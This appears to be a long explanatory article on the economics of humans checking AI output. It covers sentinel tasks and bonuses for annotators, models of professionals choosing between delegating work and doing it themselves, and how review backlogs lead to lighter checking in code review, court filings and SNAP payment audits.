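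Screeners at the airport found 88% of projected threats. They may find a smaller share of real threats, because an ethnographic study that Riz à Porta and colleagues cite found that screeners recognise some projected images as artificial. The ratings do not show how often this happens, because the raters had an hour's introduction to the possible artefacts and could take their time over each image, whereas working screeners have a queue to clear. When asked for an overall impression, the raters judged only 14% of the images to be artificial.

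It is less clear how much planted targets improve the detection of real ones. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) notes that airports use threat image projection mainly for training and for monitoring performance. Its four experiments test whether similar probes, with feedback, help people find rare targets, and one examines whether the benefit extends to targets that look different from the probes. This matters for annotators because someone who has learned to spot deliberately altered labels may still miss the AI's own errors.

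*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) reports that, in a task modelled on breast cancer screening, inserting trials with known targets did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each case. Planted targets could still be better than a single screening without them, but an employer who can afford a second annotator should compare the two options before choosing planted targets.

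### Tests of the payment schemes

Yin and colleagues tested their scheme on two data sets in which labels are costly and the employer wants a statistic. The first is a 2020 Pew Research Center survey, used to estimate what share of Americans approved of Joe Biden's or Donald Trump's messages after the election. The second is a set of protein data, used to estimate how strongly phosphorylation, a chemical modification, is linked to regions of a protein that have no fixed structure. These regions are expensive to identify in the laboratory.

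In both cases, the estimate starts from the AI's predictions for all the records. The employer then buys human labels for some of them, favoring those where the AI is likely to be far off. The employer scales the annotators' corrections to account for unchecked records and missed errors, then uses them to adjust the estimate. Suppose the AI predicts 52% approval, and annotators who catch 80% of errors check 1,000 answers chosen at random. If they change a net 16 answers from approval to disapproval, the AI probably overcounted approval by 16/0.8 = 20 answers per thousand, so the estimate becomes 50%.

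Yin and colleagues compared this design with three standard methods that used no sentinels and paid annotators enough to induce an effort of 0.8. For equally precise estimates, the sentinel design cost about 80% less in the survey and about 70% less in the protein data.

The researchers simulated the annotators, however. They calculated each annotator's effort from the model, then randomly determined whether she caught each AI error, with the probability of catching it equal to her effort. The savings show what sentinels would be worth if annotators behaved as the model assumes.

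Further simulations relaxed some of the assumptions. In one, annotators made only 25% to 75% of the effort that the employer predicted. In another, they underestimated the chance that a given task was a sentinel by a fifth. The sentinel design still gave narrower confidence intervals than the other methods. However, a narrow interval can miss the true value if the employer misjudges how many errors annotators catch. In the approval example, a true catch rate of 40% would put the AI's overcount at 40 answers per thousand and approval at 48%. The employer would therefore do better to estimate the catch rate from the sentinel results than to assume it.

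*When Thinking Pays Off* describes an experiment on bonuses in which 180 paid participants had five minutes to label up to 30 distorted images. For each image, they saw an AI's label and its confidence, then either accepted the label or gave their own answer. The first group earned 6 pence per correct label. The second earned 3 pence per correct label, plus a 3-pence bonus if the answer was their own. The third also earned 3 pence per correct label, plus a 6-pence bonus for correct answers of their own, but only on images where the AI had low confidence.

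| Payment | AI labels accepted | Overall accuracy | Accuracy on images where people usually beat the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for correct labels only | 50.5% | 64.3% | 49.9% |
| Bonus on every image | 13.0% | 63.2% | 48.2% |
| Bonus only where the AI had low confidence | 19.9% | 65.3% | 57.3% |

Both bonuses made people rely on the AI much less, but only the targeted one improved accuracy, by just one percentage point overall. Accuracy rose most on the images where people usually do better than the AI. It also rose from 81.4% to 87.1% where the AI usually does better, but fell slightly where the two are about equally good. People who received the targeted bonus worked more slowly, completing an average of 23.6 images, compared with 25.4 in the first group.

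The bonus on every image had a loophole, since participants could choose to answer for themselves and then give the AI's label. This happened in 45% of cases in that group, compared with 17% in the group without a bonus. Some participants had presumably reached the same answer independently, but others said they did it for the money. A sentinel bonus closes this loophole because the AI's label on a sentinel task is always wrong, so an annotator who repeats it earns nothing.

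## Professionals who choose between doing the work and checking the AI

Unlike an annotator, who sees an AI label whether or not she wants one, a lawyer who has to summarise a contract can write the summary herself. She therefore decides both how much work to delegate to an AI and how carefully to check its output. In Huang and colleagues' model of these two decisions, a professional may delegate work that her employer would prefer her to do herself, even if she knows exactly how often the AI errs.

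### Three ways of working

Let d be the share of tasks the lawyer delegates. When she does a task herself, she gets it right with probability w and spends effort M. When she delegates it, the AI gets it right with probability 1 − p, at no cost to her. If the AI is wrong, she notices with probability q(e), redoes the task from scratch at cost M, and again succeeds with probability w. Noticing an error and correcting it are separate steps here, so q(e) covers only the first. The share of tasks that end up correct is

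(1 − d)·w + d·[(1 − p) + p·q(e)·w],

and her average effort per task is

(1 − d)·M + d·[c(e) + p·q(e)·M].

Let V be the difference to her between a right result and a wrong one. Her gain from delegating a task instead of doing it herself is then

G(e) = M − V·(w − (1 − p)) + p·q(e)·(V·w − M) − c(e).

She saves the effort of doing the task but loses some accuracy if the AI is worse at it than she is. Checking recovers part of that loss, at a cost of c(e). The last two terms are the usual net gain from checking, where B = V·w − M.

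If G(e) is negative at every level of checking effort, the professional does all the work herself. If it is positive at some level, she delegates, and she checks the output only if the benefit of the first bit of checking outweighs the effort it takes.

In Huang and colleagues' default settings, the AI is right 65% of the time and the worker 75%. A right result is worth 8 units to her and a wrong one −6, so the difference, V, is 14. Checking with effort e reduces her payoff by e and catches an AI error with probability q(e) = 1 − 1/(1 + r·e), where r measures her checking skill. If she delegates without checking, she loses 14 × 0.10 = 1.4 units through lower accuracy. She will therefore delegate whenever doing the task herself would take more than 1.4 units of effort, even if she is very bad at checking.

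### Why a smooth curve produces a sudden switch

For any given level of checking, the lawyer's payoff is what she would get from doing everything herself, plus d·G(e). This is linear in d, so each task she delegates changes her payoff by the same amount. She therefore delegates every task if G(e) is positive and none if it is negative.

The concave detection curve affects only how much effort she puts into checking. It gives G(e) a single peak, which rises smoothly as her checking skill or the AI improves. She delegates only if that peak is above zero. When it rises above zero, she switches from writing every summary herself to delegating all of them, and she immediately checks with the effort at which G(e) peaks.

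In one example, a lawyer needs 1.3 units of effort to write a summary. The institution gains 14 units from a right result, loses 12 from a wrong one, and subtracts 30% of her effort from its payoff. The table shows what happens as she gets better at checking, measured by the share of AI errors she would notice at full effort.

| Errors noticed at full effort | What she does | Checking effort | Correct results | Her payoff | Institution's payoff |
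|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Writes it herself | – | 75.0% | 3.20 | 7.11 |
| 32% | Delegates and checks | 0.49 | 69.9% | 3.21 | 6.01 |
| 40% | Delegates and checks | 0.70 | 73.3% | 3.42 | 6.81 |
| 50% | Delegates and checks | 0.79 | 76.6% | 3.73 | 7.62 |
| 70% | Delegates and checks | 0.75 | 81.7% | 4.40 | 8.92 |

Between the first two rows, a slight improvement in skill lowers the institution's payoff by more than one unit per task. The lawyer's payoff barely changes, because at the switching point she is indifferent between the two ways of working. The effort she saves is worth exactly as much to her as the accuracy she gives up. The institution values accuracy nearly twice as much as she does and her effort less than a third as much, so at that point its payoff falls by 26/14 − 0.3, or about 1.6 units, for each unit of effort she saves.

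The lawyer's skill has to reach about 43% before the institution does better than it did without the AI. The default settings also include a minimum standard of 6.4 for the institution's payoff, which she meets when she works alone but not in the second row.

A better AI can trigger the same switch. Suppose the lawyer in the first row gets an AI that is right 66% of the time instead of 65%. She starts delegating, the share of correct results falls from 75.0% to 69.5%, and the institution's payoff drops from 7.11 to 5.94. The payoff then rises as the AI improves further, but it doesn't return to 7.11 until the AI is right about 73% of the time.

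### Who gains and who loses

The institution benefits most from giving AI to people who are slow at the task but good at checking. For example, a colleague of the lawyer in the table's second row might need 4 units of effort per summary but notice two-thirds of AI errors at full effort. AI raises this slower lawyer's value to the institution from 6.30 units per task, just below the minimum standard, to 8.13, while the faster lawyer's value falls from 7.11 to 6.01. Huang and colleagues call this widening gap between good and bad checkers "verification amplification".

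Delegation is safer with very fast workers. Someone who needs less than about 0.9 units for a summary has little effort to save, so she starts delegating only when checking the AI makes her more accurate than working alone. The institution then gains from the switch too.

All of this depends on the institution having a larger stake in accuracy than the professional does. If they weighed accuracy and effort the same way, she would delegate only when it benefited them both.

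### How much depends on the shape of the curves

The switch to delegation is sudden because the model is linear in d, so it remains sudden even if the detection curve is not concave or the effort cost is not convex. Without those assumptions, the effort people put into checking can also change suddenly.

A lawyer who needs 2 units of effort to write a summary herself always delegates. With the default curve, she starts checking once full effort would reveal 25% of errors, and her effort rises gradually from zero. Huang and colleagues also try q(e) = 1 − exp(−k·e²), on which a quick look catches almost nothing. With that curve, she checks nothing until full effort would reveal about 34% of errors, then jumps to full effort. This jump raises the institution's payoff from 4.90 to about 6.8. Her effort can also jump if its burden on her is √e, which makes the first moments of checking the most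 burdensome.

Changing the straight line itself matters more for the switch to delegation. Huang and colleagues add a small penalty that grows with the square of d, the share of work delegated, which makes the last tasks less attractive to hand over than the first. When the penalty is 0.1·d², the lawyer in the table delegates a growing share of her work as her skill rises from 31% to 39%, instead of switching all at once. The institution still loses over most of that range, but its losses build up gradually. Real professionals probably have similar reasons to mix the two ways of working, such as variety or a wish to stay in practice, so a manager should not expect every change to be as abrupt as in the basic model.

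### One clinician's chest X-rays

Huang and colleagues show how an institution might estimate these quantities from its own records. They use data on a clinician who read chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions. They count a reading as correct only if it matches expert opinion on all 14 conditions. Over 38 cases, the clinician was right 44.7% of the time alone and 39.5% with the AI, while the AI alone was right 36.8% of the time. They put the clinician's time per case at 172.5 seconds alone and 116.8 seconds with the AI.

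If the clinician delegated every case and then checked it, the extra accuracy over the AI alone must come from errors that the clinician noticed and corrected. The implied detection probability is

q(e) = (0.395 − 0.368) / (0.632 × 0.447) ≈ 9.3%,

where 0.632 is the AI error rate and 0.447 is the chance that a redone reading is right. About 107 of the 116.8 seconds went on checking, so the clinician seems to have worked hard for very little. For that much checking to be worthwhile at such a low detection rate, a correct reading would have to be worth more than an hour of the clinician's time. At that value, the lost accuracy outweighs the 56 seconds saved, so according to the model, this clinician should read the X-rays alone.

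The calculation illustrates the model but does not test it, because the formula would have turned almost any set of results into a detection probability. The estimate is also very uncertain. The accuracy figures correspond to 17, 14 and 15 correct cases out of 38. One more correct case with the AI would have doubled the estimate to about 19%, and one fewer would have reduced it to zero.

The time saving is also doubtful. The clinician took longer with the AI than without it. Huang and colleagues get 116.8 seconds by subtracting the part of the recorded time that they attribute to using the interface. They also leave out the cases in which the clinician overrode a correct AI reading, because a checker in the model never does that. The clinician did not choose to delegate anything, since the experiment determined when the AI's predictions appeared.

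### What the full radiology experiment found

The clinician's data come from a much larger study, *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026). In it, 227 radiologists assessed chest X-rays from a pool of 324 patients, with and without AI predictions and with and without the patient's clinical history. A panel of five specialists provided the standard for accuracy. The clinician was one of 33 staff radiologists in Vietnam who read each of their 60 cases under all four conditions, in sessions at least two weeks apart.

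On the two main categories of disease, the AI's predictions were more accurate than those of 78% of the radiologists. Yet seeing them did not make the radiologists more accurate on average, and slowed them by about 4%. Clinical history, which the AI did not have, did improve their accuracy. (The AI looks much weaker in the 38-case example partly because a single mistake on any of the 14 conditions makes the whole reading wrong.)

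The radiologists moved their estimates towards the AI's predictions, which helped when the AI confidently predicted that a disease was absent and hurt when its prediction was uncertain. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this pattern to two errors. The radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight compared with their own, and they treated it as independent of what they had already seen. If a shadow on the X-ray worries the radiologist and also raises the AI's estimate of disease, the AI's prediction adds little new information, but the radiologists counted it as a second piece of evidence.

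In the experiment, combining the AI's judgement with the radiologist's often made things worse, which conflicts with the model's assumption that checking can only improve an output. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who does not see its prediction. This resembles the model's all-or-nothing delegation, except that the hospital would choose case by case, based on the AI's prediction. Such a rule would also prevent professionals from delegating cases that the hospital wants them to read.

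The experiment did not measure checking skill separately, so it offers little evidence on whether radiologists who are good at checking AI gain the most from it. Among the radiologists who read the same cases with and without AI, about 48% were more accurate with it. Agarwal and colleagues cite later work in which neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted who would benefit, but radiologists who judged their own accuracy realistically gained more.

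### Training, bonuses and pay for checking

In Huang and colleagues' model, an institution can usually bring workers up to its standard more cheaply by training them to check better than by training them to do the task faster. However, this comparison assumes that one unit of either skill costs the same, and the units are arbitrary. The lawyer in the table's second row would meet the standard if training raised the share of errors she notices at full effort from 32% to about 36%. She would also meet it if training cut the effort she needs to write a summary from 1.30 to 1.28 units, because she would go back to writing the summaries herself.

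Training also has to improve error detection enough to help the institution. A short course that raises the share of AI errors noticed by her colleague in the first row from 30% to 32% makes the institution worse off, but a manager who measured only that share would think the course had succeeded.

The institution can instead increase the worker's stake in accuracy by giving her part of its gain from each correct result. With a transfer of 1 unit, the lawyer in the second row returns to writing her own summaries, and the institution's payoff rises from 6.01 to 6.36. The lawyer in the first row was already writing her own, so the institution pays her more for the same work and its payoff falls from 7.11 to 6.36. With the better checker who notices 50% of errors, the institution's payoff falls from 7.62 to 6.97 because her accuracy improves by only half a percentage point.

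Transfers work better if the institution can tailor them to each person. A transfer of only 0.3 units is enough to change the second lawyer's mind, and leaves the institution with about 6.9. But the institution would have to know each person's checking skill and speed, and colleagues might object to different bonuses for the same results. Bonuses also may not help much if people go wrong because they combine evidence badly. In the radiology experiment, Agarwal and colleagues offered some participants a bonus for accuracy, and it made no significant difference.

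If the institution can observe checking, it can reward it directly. Huang and colleagues find that such rewards lead more people to delegate and check, and narrow the range of skill levels at which AI lowers the institution's payoff. Suppose the reward is 0.3 units for a check at full effort, and proportionally less for a lighter one. The lawyer in the second row then checks at full effort. The institution's payoff, net of her reward, rises from 6.01 to 6.44, which just meets the standard.

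With the lawyer in the first row, the same offer lowers the institution's payoff from 7.11 to 6.26. She can earn the reward only on work she delegates, so she stops writing summaries herself. The institution could avoid this loss by deciding which tasks people may delegate before it starts paying them to check.

Observed effort may also be a poor guide to how well someone checks. An employer can record how long a document stays open or how often someone clicks on a source, but not how carefully she reads. The hospital that made its endoscopists spend longer on each colonoscopy found no more polyps, although they did spend the extra time. Huang and colleagues estimate that the clinician in the X-ray example checked at 90% of full effort and noticed about one AI error in eleven, so a reward based on checking time would have been close to the maximum despite the many missed errors.

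## A review team with more AI drafts than time

A team with more AI drafts than time can't give each draft as much time as it needs, the way a reviewer with a free afternoon can, because time spent on one draft leaves less for the others.

### Dividing an hour between two drafts

Suppose, as an illustration, that a reviewer has one hour for two drafts. The first has a 20% chance of containing an error and the second a 5% chance. An error does equal harm in either draft, and her detection speed, k, is 2 per hour, so she takes 30 minutes on average to find one. If she spends e₁ hours on the first draft and e₂ on the second, the expected number of escaped errors is

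0.20·exp(−2e₁) + 0.05·exp(−2e₂), where e₁ + e₂ = 1.

As long as another minute would catch more errors in one draft than in the other, she should move time towards it. She has the best split when the marginal returns are equal:

0.20·2·exp(−2e₁) = 0.05·2·exp(−2e₂).

This gives e₁ − e₂ = ln(4)/2, or about 42 minutes, so she should spend 51 minutes on the riskier draft and 9 on the safer one.

| Minutes on the 20% draft | Minutes on the 5% draft | Expected escaped errors |
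|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 0.092 |
| 51 | 9 | 0.074 |
| 60 | 0 | 0.077 |
| 9 | 51 | 0.156 |

She loses very little by ignoring the safer draft. She loses much more by mixing up the two drafts, as in the last row, than she gains from the best split. If she fully trusts a risk ranking, it has to be right at least 78% of the time to beat giving each draft half an hour.

The same rule works for any number of drafts. If some errors would do more harm than others, she multiplies each draft's risk by the harm an error would do, so she should split the hour equally if an error in the safer draft would do four times as much harm. The rule relies on diminishing returns, so if she catches almost nothing in the first half hour with any draft, she may do better to read one draft properly than to skim two.

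Now suppose another draft with a 20% risk arrives and she still has only an hour. The best plan is to spend 30 minutes on each of the two 20% drafts and none on the 5% draft. The 5% draft is as risky as before, but the risk below which she checks nothing has risen from 3.7% to 7.4% because she has more use for her time elsewhere.

Some software companies already select work for review by risk. At Meta, a model scores the risk of each proposed code change, and changes that score low enough can enter the codebase after automated review alone. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) explains that each organisation within the company can set its own threshold. Among individual developers surveyed for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 25% used AI to decide which changes deserved most attention, and 13% used it to choose between pull requests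 (packages of proposed code changes).

Reviewers of long documents also have to decide which parts to check. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) models a reviewer who can check only a fixed number of claims before passing a document. As AI produces longer documents, her approval becomes weaker evidence that they are sound. Suppose that one AI summary in five contains a single false claim, and she has time to check ten claims. If the summary makes 20 claims and she finds nothing wrong, the chance that it is sound rises from 80% to 89%. If it makes 100 claims, the chance rises only to 82%.

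### How a backlog leads to lighter checking

Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, model a team with a constant stream of incoming work. Checking one draft delays everything behind it, and the cost of this delay takes the place of the fixed hour. In their model, the escaped-error rate after effort e is

u + (p − u)·exp(−k·e),

where u is the rate of errors that no amount of review would find. This floor corresponds to a ceiling on the detection curve, with q(e) levelling off at 1 − u/p.

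A reviewer in the model glances at each draft and estimates its risk, p, from signs such as vague citations or missing calculations. Let θ be the loss from the delay that each hour of checking causes, and K the loss from an escaped error. If review can find every error, she follows the financial analyst's logarithmic rule. She passes a draft unchecked if its risk is below the review threshold, θ/(k·K), and otherwise checks it for (1/k)·ln(p·k·K/θ) hours.

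If review can find only a share Q of errors, the threshold becomes θ/(k·K·Q), because each hour of checking finds fewer errors. With Q at 55%, the threshold is almost twice as high.

Extra review time causes more delay when the team is busier. In the queueing formula that Bartolucci and Vivo use, the delay from slightly longer handling times grows with 1/(1 − ρ)², where ρ is the share of the team's time that is already taken. Other things being equal, θ is four times as high for a team that is busy 90% of the time as for one that is busy 80% of the time. A growing backlog therefore raises the review threshold, so reviewers let more drafts through unread and spend less time on the rest, even if they are neither tired nor complacent.

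Bartolucci and Vivo give an example in which the drafts become riskier but arrive at the same rate. The thresholds and waiting times in the table are theirs, and the other figures follow from their formulas.

| | Ordinary drafts | Riskier drafts |
|---|---|---|
| AI error rate | 40% | 69% |
| Review threshold | 10.6% | 32.9% |
| Drafts passed unchecked | 25% | 10% |
| Average checking time per draft | 32 minutes | 21 minutes |
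| Share of errors caught | 77% | 54% |
| Drafts with an escaped error | 9% | 32% |
| Average wait before work starts | 45 minutes | 1 hour 46 minutes |

A draft with a 30% risk gets a half-hour check in the first case and none in the second. But the share of drafts that get some checking rises from 75% to 90%, because so few of the new drafts look safe. A manager who tracked only the share checked would conclude that oversight had improved, even though the share of drafts with an error that got past review had more than tripled.

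The jump to 32.9% depends on treating K as fixed. In the example, each escaped error also takes the same team an average of 1.5 hours to rework, and those hours are more valuable when the queue is long. If K covers only the harm outside the team, and the reviewer adds the value of the rework hours, her threshold becomes θ/(k·(K + 1.5θ)), which is about 17% at the same θ. It can't exceed 33% however long the queue grows, because above that level an hour of checking saves more than an hour of rework. A team that repairs its own mistakes therefore has more reason to keep checking in a busy period than the basic rule implies.

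A fixed threshold is also risky because a dishonest submitter who learns it can make a draft look just safe enough to avoid review. Bartolucci and Vivo suggest adding random checks when submitters may be dishonest.

### When faster work makes the queue longer

Errors that return as rework can lengthen a queue even when AI reduces the average time a task takes. In Bartolucci and Vivo's main example, a task done by hand takes about an hour, with little variation. With AI, the team spends half an hour reviewing each draft. In 15% of cases an error gets past review, and the rework takes 2.3 hours on average. The average AI-assisted task therefore takes 0.85 hours of human time instead of 1.

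The average wait before the team starts a task is

a·E[T²] / (2(1 − a·E[T])),

where a is the number of tasks that arrive per hour, T is the time one task takes, and E denotes an average. The square appears because long tasks do disproportionate harm. A three-hour repair delays each waiting task for longer than a one-hour job does, and more tasks arrive while it is going on. AI lowers E[T] from 1 to 0.85 but raises E[T²] from 1.10 to 1.63.

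| Tasks arriving per hour | Average wait, work by hand | Average wait, work with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 33 minutes | 42 minutes |
| 0.76 | 1 hour 45 minutes | 1 hour 45 minutes |
| 0.90 | 5 hours | 3 hours 7 minutes |

AI lengthens the wait when the arrival rate is below about 0.76. At higher rates, the manual team is so close to its limit that the saving in average time matters more than the occasional long repair.

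The effect is weaker if we count working time as well as waiting time. At 0.5 tasks an hour, both teams take about 93 minutes from a task's arrival to its completion. With these numbers, the AI-assisted team's total time is never more than about a minute longer, and it is shorter when work is either scarce or plentiful. A longer queue matters most where waiting does harm, as it does for patients or customers who may give up.

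The example also shows that fast drafting may add little to a team's capacity. Drafting with AI takes almost no human time, but the team's limit rises only from 1 to 1.18 tasks an hour. If 1.1 tasks arrive per hour, a team working manually falls increasingly behind, and it has to use AI for at least 61% of tasks to keep up. If other departments or customers deal with the escaped errors, the team will record only half an hour per task and a capacity of 2 tasks an hour, although much of that apparent gain is work that someone else now does.

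### A company that doubled its code changes

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technology chief told them to use AI to double the number of pull requests they completed. By April 2026, the average developer was opening 44.3 a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. The company's total volume had grown 3.1-fold but its number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so the load on each reviewer doubled.

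| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated review | 19% | 84% |

The median reviewer wrote comments on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a fairly fixed amount of time for careful reading, and spread it over more and larger changes. (The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61.)

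The wait for careful review also grew. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of pull requests with a commented review took at least 63 hours from first commit to merging. That threshold peaked at 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026. Overall delays fell mainly because more changes skipped this kind of review.

The queueing model broadly predicts this, but it assumes that reviewers decide for themselves how much to check. In the study, some of the lighter checking was company policy, since managers introduced automated review and later automatic approval. The study doesn't show whether the riskiest changes got the most careful reviews. AI-authored pull requests were about as likely to get a human review as comparable ones without the AI label.

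Despite the lighter checking, the share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change fell slightly. He et al. take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but the revert share can stay steady even when many problems remain.

Developers often repair a faulty change with a new one instead of undoing it. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests. The researchers had no records linking fixes to faults, so they couldn't tell whether the extra fixes dealt with old problems or new ones. In the two weeks after an AI-authored change was merged, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same part of the codebase. This test misses repairs made later or by other people.

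A revert also requires someone to notice the problem. A security hole may go unnoticed for years, and code that is merely hard to maintain may never be reverted. Rapid growth also lowers the revert rate, because some of this month's reverts undo changes from earlier months, when there were fewer changes, but the calculation divides them by this month's larger total. And when volume triples, there can be many more reverts even if the rate falls slightly.

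If quality really did hold up, it may be because the AI made fewer serious errors than the developers did, because the automated reviewers caught them, or because human comments had never prevented many reverts. The study can't distinguish between these explanations.

Patent offices provide more direct evidence that time pressure weakens review. When examiners are promoted, they get fewer hours for each application. *Flow-by-Flow* cites research finding that they then search less and grant more patents, a smaller share of which are valid. These examiners were not checking AI output, but because their allotted time changed, this is better evidence about effort than a comparison of busy reviewers with less busy ones.

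Organisations that accept work from outsiders have less control over how much they have to review. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) describes an examination of 300 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, which found that at least 50 contained fabricated citations that three to five expert reviewers had missed. Any of the reviewers could have looked up a reference, but checking every reference in every paper would take far more time than they have. At the open-source software project cURL, the share of vulnerability reports that were valid fell to about 5% in 2025 as AI-generated reports came in, so the maintainers read about 20 reports for each real flaw they found.

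### Does checking capacity limit the use of AI?

Catalini and colleagues extend the problem from one team to the whole economy. They argue that computing power keeps lowering the cost of producing work with AI, while the cost of verifying it depends on human time and experience. In their model, the cost of verification is the expert's wage times the time a mistake takes to become apparent, divided by her experience. A compiler reveals some coding errors in milliseconds, but a bad investment may take years to show. Experience speeds up checking, but if experts' pay rises faster than their speed, verification still becomes more expensive. The supply of experts may also shrink, because AI takes over the routine work that juniors used to learn from.

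If AI output grows faster than people's capacity to verify it, they can check a shrinking share of it. Catalini and colleagues expect organisations to turn to sampling. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) find that leading open-source AI projects produce more code than before, with fewer human review comments per line. They propose that independent auditors select some of an AI company's research work and ask the people responsible to explain it without AI help. If nobody can explain it, development of that work would stop until someone does.

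The software company's experience supports only part of the argument. It was short of careful reviewers but still shipped twice as much code per developer, with people examining the code less closely. Verification capacity therefore limits how much AI output people can properly check. It limits how much they use only if an organisation refuses to release unchecked work, and Catalini and colleagues expect many firms to release it.

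One objection is that checking can be far easier than doing. Catalini and colleagues accept this for mathematical proofs and protein structures, where people can confirm an answer without understanding how the AI found it. *Flow-by-Flow* excludes fields with mechanical checks from its argument. In such fields, more computing power can allow more verification.

AI can also review AI output in other fields, as it did at the software company. Catalini and colleagues reply that an AI reviewer may share the blind spots of the AI it checks. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) adds that even with better verification, each piece of work must be checked separately, and that checking a complex scientific claim is hard to divide into parallel tasks. This seriously limits human experts, but it matters less for AI reviewers because an organisation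 can run thousands of them at once. Their shared blind spots are the larger concern.

Organisations can also hire more reviewers. *Flow-by-Flow* calculates that if the workload grows by a constant percentage each year, this only postpones the overload. At 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers postpones it by 2.6 years, and even a permanent 95% cut in the workload postpones it by only 11.4 years. The calculation is correct, but endless percentage growth is much more plausible for a patent office that anyone can write to than for a hospital with a fixed group of patients. A company that orders its own AI drafts can also limit the workload by ordering fewer.

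The most important objection is that a more accurate AI needs less checking. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) replies that people can learn how far to trust an AI only through experience, and that the experience needed grows in proportion to the AI's output. Whether that is true depends on what an organisation will tolerate. The number of consecutive clean drafts the financial analyst needed in her audit was about 3 divided by her error limit. With a limit of 1%, that is about 300 drafts, whether the AI goes on to write a thousand or a million of the same kind.

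But suppose an organisation can tolerate only a fixed number of failures, F, among N outputs. The highest failure rate it can tolerate is then F/N, and the audit has to check about 3N/F outputs without finding a failure. That number grows in proportion to N. An organisation that can tolerate 30 failures a year has to audit about a tenth of everything the AI produces, and one that can tolerate only three has to audit about all of it. *Flow-by-Flow* argues that fields with severe or irreversible harms should count failures this way.

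## Reviewers helped by automated checks, and what happens when the checks stop

An organisation that has to audit a tenth of its AI's output needs its reviewers to catch more errors per hour. Extra effort catches fewer additional errors as the detection curve flattens, whereas a better tool raises the curve, so reviewers catch more with the same effort.

If the financial analyst checks for fifteen minutes instead of ten, she catches 95% of errors instead of 86%. A tool that halved her search time would let her catch 98% in ten minutes. Neither more time nor faster searching would help her catch an error she would not recognise, like the DNA mistake that all 12 teaching experts accepted. For that, she needs a tool that points the error out, which raises the maximum share of errors she can catch.

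If reviewers catch more errors in less time without raising more false alarms, the curve has probably risen. A higher catch rate alone could mean either that they had better tools or that they worked harder.

### An experiment with court filings

When a defendant does not respond to a lawsuit, the plaintiff can ask for a default judgment, which decides the case without a trial. The Superior Court of Los Angeles receives up to 30,000 such requests a year in debt cases. Its staff have about four minutes per case to verify more than a dozen legal requirements. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, audited 188 requests the court had granted. They found that 4% had defects that should have prevented the judgment, and 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount.

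The researchers built an AI assistant that recommends whether a case meets each requirement. It extracts quotes and tables from the filings, discards any it cannot find in the originals, and writes a recommendation that cites the rest. A reviewer can open the cited page to check a quote or table.

In the experiment, researchers randomly assigned 66 law students to work with or without the assistant. After 80 minutes of training, each student reviewed 12 cases against seven requirements, with up to ten minutes per case. In 204 paired observations, students with the assistant were 6.0% more accurate, with accuracy rising from about 88% to 94%, so the share of wrong decisions almost halved. They also took 25.9% less time per requirement, with the average falling from about 49 seconds to 37. They saved the most time on requirements that involved searching many pages for a particular fact, such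 as the date of the last payment.

Accuracy also counts decisions about requirements that a case did meet, so it does not measure detection alone. The detailed results imply that students caught 67 of 89 defects without the assistant (75%) and 75 of 89 with it (84%). Over the same cases, false alarms fell from about 145 to 77, so the assistant did not simply make students more willing to reject cases. Most of the gain in accuracy came from fewer false alarms, and the evidence on detection is weaker because there were few defects.

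The students had to check both the debt buyers' filings and the AI's recommendations. They corrected most of the AI's mistakes but accepted some that unaided students had avoided. The assistant alone was right about 93% of the time, averaged over the seven requirements. A student who accepted every recommendation unread would have done almost as well as those who checked, so the experiment shows that the assistant was useful but provides little evidence of how much the checking added.

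Worledge and colleagues also note that court staff have more experience than the students and less time per case. Weeks or months of use could make reviewers rely on the assistant too much or too little. They plan a year-long study with the court.

### Errors that leave no trace in the file

An assistant that reads a case file cannot find information that is missing from it. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) examines this problem in the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps low-income households in the United States buy food. From October 2027, states whose payment errors reach 6% of benefits must pay part of the programme's cost. They can reduce errors by having an experienced worker recheck some cases before payments go out.

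The study compares three ways to organise this. In risk-based review, workers start with the cases a statistical model rates as riskiest and search chosen parts of each, such as income or housing costs. In AI-flagged review, a language model compares the documents with the caseworker's entries, and workers check only the discrepancies it flags. In combined review, workers check the flags first and then search the cases without flags.

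These results are simulated, unlike those of the court experiment. The payment errors come from real state audits, but Chohlas-Wood had to assume how well the AI and the workers would perform. In the main simulation, the AI flags 80% of the errors that are visible in a file, and 80% of its flags point to real errors. A worker takes five minutes to check a flag and corrects 80% of the real errors. An ordinary check of one part of a case takes ten minutes and has a 50% chance of correcting everything wrong there.

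Twenty-seven jurisdictions start at or above the 6% limit. AI-flagged review brings 19 of them below the limit, risk-based review brings 25, and combined review brings 26. Where risk-based and combined review both succeed, risk-based review typically costs about seven times as much as combined review.

AI-flagged review falls short because some errors can't be detected from the case file. The AI can catch a wage copied incorrectly from a pay slip by comparing the two figures, but if an applicant never mentions a second job, no document in the file contradicts the application. Under the study's assumptions, reviewers using flags correct at most 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of visible errors and no hidden ones, while ordinary checks correct half of each kind. AI-flagged review can therefore remove more errors than ordinary checks only if at least 78% of errors are visible. In the simulation, AI-flagged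 review quickly brings California below the limit but never brings Massachusetts below it.

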